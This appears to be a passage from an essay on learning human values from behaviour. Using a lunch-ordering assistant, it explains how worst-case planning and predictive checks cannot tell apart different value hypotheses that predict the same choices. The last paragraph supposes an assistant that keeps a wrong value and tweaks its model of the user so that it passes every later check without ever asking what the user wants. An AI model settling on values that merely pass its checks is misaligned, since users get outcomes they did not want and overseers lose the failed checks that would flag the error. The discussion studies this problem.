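The lunch assistant could use a version of "health" that predicts only that the user picks salad between 35% and 95% of the time. The tempted user fits this, so the assistant would have no reason to eliminate "health". But a version of "taste" that allowed 5% to 65% would fit just as well, and the assistant could never tell the two apart from this user's lunches. Planning for the worst case over both, the assistant would order the mixed plate, which is worth 0.7 to either kind of user.

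The designer has to choose the ranges. If they are too narrow, the assistant can still eliminate the right values, and if they are too wide, it learns almost nothing from the user's choices.

### Better predictions from the wrong values

All these methods respond to bad predictions, which isn't enough for an agent learning values. Suppose the predictive check rejects "taste" and the assistant looks for a hypothesis that predicts 40% salad. "Health, but tempted" and "taste, but dieting" both do, and no check on the lunches can distinguish them, whatever measure it uses.

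Even the convergence that Sterkenburg and de Heide restore doesn't help here, because their theorem is about predicting observations correctly. They set aside the goal of finding the correct hypothesis, partly because two hypotheses can make identical predictions from some point on.

The assistant may well choose the wrong repair. It already lists cake as what the user wants, so the smallest change is to keep that value and adjust the human model until it predicts 40%. The assistant would then pass every later check on the user's lunches, so no failed prediction would prompt it to ask what the user wants.
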